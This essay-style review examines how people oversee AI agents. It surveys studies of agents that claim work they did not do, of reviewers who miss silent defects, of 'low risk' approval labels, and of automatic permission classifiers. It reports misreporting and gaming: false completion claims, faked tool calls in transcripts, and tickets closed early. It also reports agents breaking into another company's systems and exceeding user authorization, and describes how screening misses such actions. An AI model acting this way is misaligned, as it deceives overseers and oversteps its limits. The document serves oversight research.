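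In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy, and the simpler check did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterward, even though the installation normally creates it.

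These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, probably in part because the model is newer. FaithDetector also had an easier question. The annotators had decided what was true from the same records that FaithDetector read, so those records always contained the evidence it needed. Advani's correct answers came from a database comparison that the judges did not see. The annotators and FaithDetector may also have made some of the same mistakes. A checker like FaithDetector can find a report that goes beyond the agent's records, but not a failure that left no trace in them, such as a bank returning a refund after the agent has stopped.

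Another method uses a model's internal activity to predict false reports of completion. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in three small open models as they worked, often on tasks where they couldn't access a file or source they needed. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the activity that tended to precede a false report. If the estimated risk rose too high, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence before continuing or answering. This reduced false reports of completion by 40.6% on average. The method can intervene before the overseer reads anything, but it needs access to the model's internal states, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. The models tested were also far smaller than the leading ones.

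Any method that compares a report with a transcript is reliable only if the transcript is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, into an incident where OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A checker that relied on those transcripts could have confirmed work that never happened. The end state is harder to fake if the overseer's software reads it directly from the provider or the database.

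### Why agents report work they have not done

The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of finished work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader relies on the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can score as well as finished work, and honestly reporting that the work is unfinished may score worse. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) popularized this idea as "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt acknowledges that he often gives agents very difficult, hard-to-check tasks, which makes the problem more common and more visible in his own work.

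Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the first, the grader cannot distinguish real completion from claimed completion, so it rewards both. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report. An agent that had learned to report completion would then behave exactly like one that had learned to complete tasks, until it was given a long task such as reading 519 files. Developers could address the first problem with better graders, but the second would also require training tasks long or tedious enough for agents to fall short.

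Smyth and colleagues did not test either account. The most direct evidence they cite is OpenAI's own explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite an experiment in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without making them correspondingly more accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a related case in which a model trained to simulate a computer's responses learned to add assurances of success to them. Its scores from a judge model rose, but its accuracy did not.

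*Babysitting AI Agents* includes a user's account of a support agent whose owners measured it by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

These cases show that rewards can produce false signs of success, but not how much of the overclaiming in current agents is due to rewards. A direct test, which none of the studies here ran, would be to train two versions of the same agent, one with a grader that sees only the report and one with a grader that also checks the records, and compare their reports.

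The evidence from OpenAI's attempt to fix this is mixed. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Yet in OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Perhaps the training did not carry over from impossible tasks to merely tedious ones, or other parts of the training outweighed it.

It is also unclear whether agents make more false reports on harder tasks, as we would expect if they make them because real work takes effort. METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. But in AppWorld, false successes made up 88% of the failures with a recorded status on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. The AppWorld models were old, and the figures leave out runs that succeeded or wrote no status, so they neither support nor refute the explanation.

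Some false reports may have simpler causes than learned exaggeration. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. It may have reconstructed a familiar argument from memory instead of checking the one it was given. A model that does this could falsely report a line-by-line check, and a grader that penalized exaggeration might not fix the problem.

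### What developers now measure

Developers themselves have begun to test for false reports, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges in one that Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work.

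Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Claude Fable 5's results show how much the setting matters. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's analysis of Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of 100 reviews, and 40 of those 53 reports were misleading. The two tests used different tasks and definitions, so both results can be right, but someone who had read only the 4.6% figure would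 have little reason to expect the 40 misleading reports in OverclaimBench.

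## Why do people accept finished work that is wrong?

A false "complete" may do no harm, because the overseer can still check the work and find the fault. In 71 cases in *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, the agent handed over faulty code that had passed its tests. The participants corrected the code in only 28 of those cases.

### A check that covered only the basics

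Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions, for jobs such as scheduling classes and adding up members' bills. The agent changed the file directly. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it. They could hand in a function only after it passed a set of hidden tests.

The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant got correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed the tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, a fault that the tests did not reveal.

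At the start, the researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that every requirement or unusual case was right. But participants did not know how often the agent would be wrong, and half of the functions that passed at the first attempt had a defect.

One function had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and this code gave a different result.

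### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the tests, and in 40 they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects that they found in other ways, such as reading the code.

That leaves 43 cases in which the participant handed in faulty code.

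| What the participant did | Missed cases | What this could look like in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 | Sees a pass and hands in the code |
| Checked in a general way | 23 | Reruns the supplied example, or asks the agent to "check" the code |
| Tested a different risk | 5 | Tries a canceled charge |
| Produced revealing evidence but misunderstood it | 5 | Tries a charge with an equal refund, and sees nothing wrong with the balance |
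| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Notices the refund problem, but the final code still has it |

Only some of these are misread signals. A participant who ran the required tests and stopped may have misread a pass as proof that the code was correct, or may have decided that a laboratory exercise didn't deserve more effort. In the interviews, one participant said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more.

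The 28 participants whose checks were too general or aimed at a different risk are harder to classify. Their checks gave them new signals, such as a correct answer on the supplied example. That answer was evidence that the function handled the example, but the function would have produced it even with the defect. Anyone who took it to mean that the whole function worked misread it.

The five cases of misunderstood evidence are the most obvious misreadings, because the wrong result was on the screen. In the last four cases, the participant had already seen the problem and did not need a clearer signal to notice it.

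Reminding people what a pass covers might have persuaded some of them to look further, but they would still have had to think of trying a refund themselves. One participant who did find a defect had noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, although the instructions required the function to treat them alike. Noticing this meant comparing the requirements with the evidence to find what was missing.

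### Confidence did not follow the results

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 for every task, while the share of defects caught ranged from 8% to 75%. In the hardest task, the function was supposed to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 participants caught this, and the group's average confidence was still 4.1.

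Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had performed. In the second half, participants caught 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. More of their tests addressed a relevant risk and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Suspicion may too, because seeing their results gave participants a stronger hint than people usually get at work. One participant concluded from the results that "there might be a trap in the questions."

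Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. They gave the rating afterward, so finding a fault may have made them feel thorough. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but they must have spent some of the extra time repairing it.

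Visible activity was a poor guide to good checking. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading or thinking, although the logs cannot show that. A company that judged its reviewers by clicks and messages could easily reward the ones who miss defects.

A larger experiment found similar overconfidence in a narrower task. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model, about half of which were wrong. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took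 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to detect one.

When a comment explaining an assertion left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than when they had no comment, but no more accurate. An agent's vague summary of its own work could plausibly have the same effect.

These rates suggest that an approval may add little. If 5% of an agent's assertions were wrong and reviewers performed as they did in the experiment, about 3.5% of the assertions they approved would still be wrong, and they would have rejected a quarter of the correct ones. Reviewers who rarely see an error might do worse.

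The two studies differ on whether skill helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience of any kind predicted accuracy. Writing a good test for a whole function may depend more on programming skill than judging a single line does.

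### A visible failure may help, briefly

An obvious mistake can make people more careful. In an interview before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, one person said that an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." Similarly, a study of 22 professional analysts, cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), found that the analysts began by checking what the AI had done and didn't ask whether the results made sense unless something looked off.

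The programming experiment allowed a rough test of how long the effect lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. A single correct task may have been enough to restore their trust.

The 11 cases came from only six people, so the result is fragile. The drop to 9% is also oddly large. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in each half of the session. If the failure had made them more careful only briefly, they should have returned to about that rate. Perhaps a correct result right after a failure is especially reassuring, but chance and differences between the tasks may also have contributed. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive.

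### What overseers read at work

Interviews and fieldwork can show what overseers look at in ordinary work, where nobody plants defects and counts how many of them reviewers find. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result instead, using four substitutes for reading everything.

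Two of these were the agent's plan and its test results. The third was a quick look at summaries, file lists or the agent's stated reasons. One developer compared each piece of work with the agent's reasoning for it, and could then see that "it did the right thing based on what it said." This check can catch an agent whose work contradicts its stated reasoning, but it would miss one that misunderstood the task.

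The fourth reason was trust in the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit." But good and bad code both look legitimate to someone who cannot recognize bad Go. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed. Their agreement is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes, unlike the Royal Majesty's two position estimates, which were wrong in the same way.

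The developers relied on these habits because they found code they hadn't written slow to understand, there was a lot of it, and they felt they had to review the whole change again each time the agent fixed something. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the habits "necessary adaptations" and not lazy shortcuts. The interviews are better evidence that the habits were necessary than that they weren't lazy, since people seldom describe their own habits as lazy. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the interviewers did, and most gave their agents small tasks that were fairly easy to review.

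Passi and Singh saw a much better check, though one with limits, in the biology laboratory where one fly had represented the group. In another task there, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line did not rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

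This plot could expose many errors, but not all. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while the language MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moved data between them without allowing for this, every label would be off by one video frame. The code would run and the plot would still look plausible. Even an expert who had chosen this check carefully would need a different one to find the mistake.

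People may also check one part of the work carefully and other parts less carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

### When light checking makes sense

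Perhaps most of these people were behaving sensibly. If an agent is usually right, checking everything wastes time that could be better spent. The developers in the interviews adjusted their effort to the task. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy with "letting the agent just run wild." Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have shifted their attention rather than withdrawn it.

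Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking pays. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, and *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Fixing an error now takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly *q/κ*, and each one found saves *c − R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

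*q > κ ÷ (c − R)*.

In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 to deal with it if it gets through. Checking saves time overall if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. For the online shop, suppose the agent falsely reports success in 6% of cases, as the customer-service agents described earlier did, and that finding a failed refund takes a minute on average. Checking then saves the manager time overall if a missed failure takes at least 17 minutes longer to deal with than one caught immediately. A complaint from an angry customer could easily take that long.

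Light checking is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, someone can reverse them, and the overseer knows they are rare. The programming experiment met the first condition because a wrong answer had no real consequences. Participants could therefore justify putting in little effort, and the low rate of fixed defects may exaggerate how careless they would be at work. Their confidence is harder to justify, because someone who decides that a task isn't worth checking has no reason to be nearly certain that the work meets every requirement, especially with an unfamiliar agent. In the second half of the session, participants had even seen that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

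The error rate is the hardest condition to satisfy. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%, an overseer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few people who stop checking have done that. *Looks Fine to Me* quotes a user who checked an AI system's work at first, decided it was doing a good job and then stopped. A short run of successes justifies some trust, but overseers who check lightly miss some of the failures that would have corrected their estimate.

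Overestimating an agent can lose the overseer more time than it saves, even though it feels efficient. In Lijo's example, if the agent is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts and the overseer believes the error rate is a tenth of the true one, the overseer saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33 overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, a reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

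The formula also assumes that a person who keeps looking will eventually find the error. The 23 general checks show how this can fail. A participant could have rerun the same billing example for an hour without learning anything about refunds. For people who don't know where to look, *κ* is very large, so checking isn't worthwhile under the formula. This implies that beginners had the least reason to check the agent's work, even though they most needed to.

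Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker and an employer. The worker weighs the effort of checking against their own gain from good work or loss from bad work. If the employer loses more from an error than the worker does, a worker who is poor at finding errors may rationally check little or nothing, even without any bias or false belief, and leave the employer worse off than without AI. In the shop, skipping a check saves the manager a minute, but the customer has to wait for her $120.

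People can reverse a mistake only after they notice it. A shop can resend a failed refund once the customer complains. A biologist could rerun an analysis in which every label was one frame off, but has no reason to if the plot looks right.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes furthest in arguing against human checking. He argues that human review of agents' code has become a rubber stamp and that requiring it for routine changes is wasteful. He proposes that independent agents review the code instead, while people handle high-risk changes, unusual designs and work for which someone is legally responsible. The experiments give some support to the claim that human review is a rubber stamp, since participants missed most silent defects and half of the wrong assertions. They do not show that a second agent would do better. Monperrus accepts that two agents may share blind spots,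 and the judge models described earlier were often poor at detecting false success.

Reserving human review for difficult cases also assumes that people will still understand the code when one arises. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood code written with AI. Participants who reviewed an agent's changes file by file understood the code better than those who accepted changes automatically, but less, on average, than those who used a chatbot instead of an agent. The more engaged participants may have chosen to review more, so the comparison does not prove that reviewing improved their understanding. If it did, a developer who stopped reading routine changes would be less prepared to judge a risky one.

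## What does "low risk" tell someone who must approve an action?

People may still get a chance to repair faulty code after accepting it, but an approver can prevent the harm altogether by refusing a request. To make that decision, the approver may have only a line of text and a rating, such as the online shop's "Refund $120 to this customer? Low risk."

### Five things the label can mean

The rating could rest on any of these judgments:

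- Harm is unlikely. Perhaps one refund in 1,000 goes wrong.
- Harm would be small. The shop can lose no more than $120.
- The shop can undo the action and get its money back.
- A classifier, a program that sorts actions, gave the refund a score below some threshold.
- The refund belongs to a listed type, such as "refunds under $200".

The documentation of OpenHands, a toolkit for building software agents, uses three of these meanings. OpenHands' *Security* defines "LOW" as "Read-only, no state changes", which is a type of action. Another OpenHands page defines it as "minimal security impact", or small harm. For a third component, OpenHands converts a score from an outside monitoring service into a risk level. In one common setup, the model that proposes an action also rates it, so a model that has misunderstood a command will probably misrate it too.

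Products also rate the same action differently. According to its *Core Concepts* guide, ai-tool-guard, a small library that screens agents' actions, rates processing a payment as "high" and refuses it by default. OpenHands rates requests to outside services, which an agent would use to send a refund, as "MEDIUM", and by default it asks for approval only at "HIGH" or "UNKNOWN". One product could therefore block the shop's refund while the other lets it go out without asking for approval. The ai-tool-guard guide also gives sending an email as an example of "bounded, reversible impact", although the customer will still have read the first message even if the shop emails a correction.

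### When the meanings disagree

Suppose the shop's agent asks to read a settings file that contains the password for the shop's payment account.

| Meaning of "low risk" | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Harm is unlikely | Probably, if the agent uses the password only to log in |
| Harm would be small | No, since anyone with the password could move the shop's money |
| The action can be undone | No, although the shop can change the password afterward |
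| The score is below a threshold | That depends on the classifier |
| The action is of a listed type | Yes, if the list includes reading files |

When an agent reads a password, nothing on the computer changes, but nobody can undo the read. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, use this kind of case to argue that software should control some reads before they happen.

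In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A prompt that described the password file as "read-only, low risk" would fit the preference for read-only access but omit that the file contains sensitive data.

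### One word for likelihood and severity

Some ratings come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose the shop rates an action "low" if the chance of harm is below 1% and the loss would be below $1,000, and "medium" if it exceeds one of these limits.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens | Rating | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
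| Large refund | 0.9% | $900 | Low | $8.10 |
| Small store credit | 0.01% | $10 | Low | $0.001 |
| Discount code | 1.1% | $50 | Medium | $0.55 |

The first two actions get the same rating, although the average loss from one is 8,100 times that from the other. The discount code gets a worse rating than the large refund but costs the shop about a fifteenth as much on average. A grid with more rows and columns would reduce these errors, but every cell would still cover a range of risks.

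A verbal rating also leaves the reader to guess the numbers. The designer may call any probability below 1% "low", while the manager takes the word to mean "practically never". They may be considering different people's losses too, since $120 could be a small loss for the shop and a large one for the customer.

### Two thousand low-risk actions

Even a precise rating of one action does not show the risk of letting an agent work for weeks. If each action has a probability *p* of causing harm, and *n* actions are independent, the probability of at least one harm is

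*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of 2,000 actions causes harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An agent that takes 40 actions a day would reach 2,000 in 50 days. The chance of harm passes 50% after 693 actions. To keep it below 5% over all 2,000, the shop would need to keep the risk per action to about 1 in 39,000 or less.

The actions may not be independent. If one wrong setting could spoil every refund, the shop might have a long run without trouble and then many failures at once. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all 2,000 actions go wrong and a 99.9% chance that none do. The average is still two harmful actions, but a manager who has prepared for an occasional bad refund would not be ready for 2,000 of them.

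Some actions are harmful only in combination. Twenty refunds of $120 to the same bank account might each be rated "low risk" under a $200 limit, but together they take $2,400 from the shop. To detect this, the software has to check the earlier refunds as well as the one awaiting approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screening system whose classifier does this for some sequences. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier judges what the program would do, even if the command to run it looks harmless.

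### How coding agents decide when to ask

When a coding agent's model proposes a command, the surrounding software compares it with a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Many agents also work in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks their commands can reach. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. They note that a single task, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts.

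Two of the leading products now have a model answer most of these prompts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, actions that the sandbox permits run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when an action would go beyond the sandbox, a second agent reads the proposed action and a shortened record of the conversation, then approves or denies the action. According to *Add guardian approval MVP*, the description of the code that introduced this reviewer, the first version approved any action with a risk score below 80, so an action that scored 79 could run without a person seeing it.

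A later version separated the level of risk from how far the user has authorized the action, which a single score combines. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a field for each. OpenAI (2026) says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them, so "approved" in the log does not mean that the action was low risk.

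Anthropic's Claude Code sorts actions in three steps. Tools that only read or search files pass automatically, as do actions that the user's own rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because developers can review them in the project's version history. Everything else goes to a classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at more length about anything it flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. Each step uses a different meaning of "low risk": the action is of a listed type, someone can reverse it, or a model judged it to be low risk. The user sees no prompt when an action passes, whichever step allowed it.

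### How often screening misses harmful actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary actions. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 cases and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions. Its quick first decision alone missed 6.6% of the cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer false alarms.

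In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A more accurate estimate of harm would not have corrected these errors, because they concerned permission.

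Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of this kind. The two companies used different cases, so their figures can't be used to judge which product is safer. Each company also tested its own system. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had found, partly because file edits bypassed the classifier.

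### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Anthropic thinks many of them click without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse some requests.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. People may also reject plans more often than commands because they have preferences about how to do a job, but few have a preference about a routine command.

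A controlled test offers better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic screening blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the screening allowed.

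The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at stake. That probably made them less careful, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

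In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar and "after that, I stopped caring." These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than 47.7%.

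Users can also stop the prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such commands can run almost any program, so this rule makes a huge range of actions a "listed type" and removes the prompt for all of them.

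### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Careful reading helps only if the approval prompt contains what the reader needs. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not give them enough information to decide.

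The main problem was that prompts showed commands instead of their effects. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a dense script with an error check, a replacement and a search. It also offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent can reach. The prompt could have shown the actual effect, one changed word, in a single line.

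These reports do not show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. Clearer wording also would not have directly helped in the 80 reports where users had approved everything in advance. Zhong and colleagues argue that unclear prompts and blanket approval are connected, since people who get many prompts they cannot interpret have little reason to keep reading them.

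Their proposed remedy, a file system they built called YoloFS, makes most of an agent's file changes reversible by holding them in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user no longer has to judge each change beforehand. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because it cannot undo a read. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. The same approach would not work for the shop's refund, because the payment provider's records are outside the file system.

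### Letting people write the rules

Perhaps people would make better decisions if they set their limits before the prompts began. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

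One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
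|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model screened first | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval.

The comparison is not entirely fair to this group, because participants who chose "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused. But even if every action that did not reach a prompt counted as a refusal, the group would have approved 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw them all. Setting rules may have made people feel that the remaining requests were already within their limits, but Yan did not test this explanation. Yan also assigned some later recruits only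 to the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random.

Yan's study also shows a weakness in labeling actions by type. A model used the names and descriptions of 120 software tools to sort them by what they do, such as deleting or spending. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. The model also labeled each tool rather than each request, so a refund tool would get the same label for a $120 refund as for a $12,000 one.

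### The case for sorting actions by risk

Without some way to sort actions, people would face more prompts than they could read. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, and at 30 seconds per prompt, reading them would take six hours. The automatic reviewer denied seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those, which left three questions for a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

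Screening can also greatly reduce the accumulated risk. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and an agent takes 2,000 actions. A human reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would have about an 82% chance of missing at least one. Screening that catches 89% would lower that chance to about 20%, or to 29% at the 17% miss rate Anthropic found in real sessions. These figures assume that every harmful action reaches the reviewer and that misses are independent. Even with screening, a 20% to 29% chance of harm is too high to call "low risk".

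It is less certain that people read more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In Yan's study, participants who had a model screen the routine actions saw the same seven unrequested actions as those who had to review every action themselves. They approved 46% of the seven, slightly more than the other group's 40%. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this does not refute the case for sorting, but it suggests that people need more than extra time to make a good decision.

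The argument for sorting also supports using ratings to decide which actions need a prompt, but it gives much less support to printing "low risk" on the prompt itself. If the software rates the $120 refund as safe enough to send, it could send it without a prompt. If the manager's judgment is needed, perhaps because the software cannot determine whether the coat was damaged, the label may discourage the manager from checking for damage. A label could still help put the most dangerous requests first in a long queue.

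The claim that a "low risk" label makes people less careful is an inference. Neither Anthropic's test nor Yan's varied a risk label, and the interviews and file-damage reports could not isolate the effect of one. The inference is plausible because people already approve most dangerous commands without any reassurance. Researchers could test it by showing two groups the same dangerous command, labeling it "low risk" for only one group, and comparing how many people in each group refuse.

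## What can be concluded from no output and no alert?

When no alert appears, people don't have even a label such as "low risk" to question. On August 14, 2003, control room operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, took an absence of alarms to mean that their power lines were working. Three major lines failed that afternoon without an alarm. Soon after 4 p.m., a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived.

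### The alarms that stopped at 2:14

FirstEnergy's control software collected measurements from the grid and raised an alarm when equipment changed state or passed a limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 2:14 p.m. New data piled up behind it, and no more alarms reached the screens or the log. The rest of the software kept collecting accurate data, so the operators could have found a failed line by searching their other displays, but they had no reason to because they did not know the alarms had stopped.

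The computer support staff knew that something was wrong, but not what. They received automatic pages when remote terminals began to fail at 2:20, when the main server failed at 2:41, and when its backup, which had taken over the stalled alarm program, failed at 2:54. At 3:08 the staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not test whether an alarm would get through or ask the operators.

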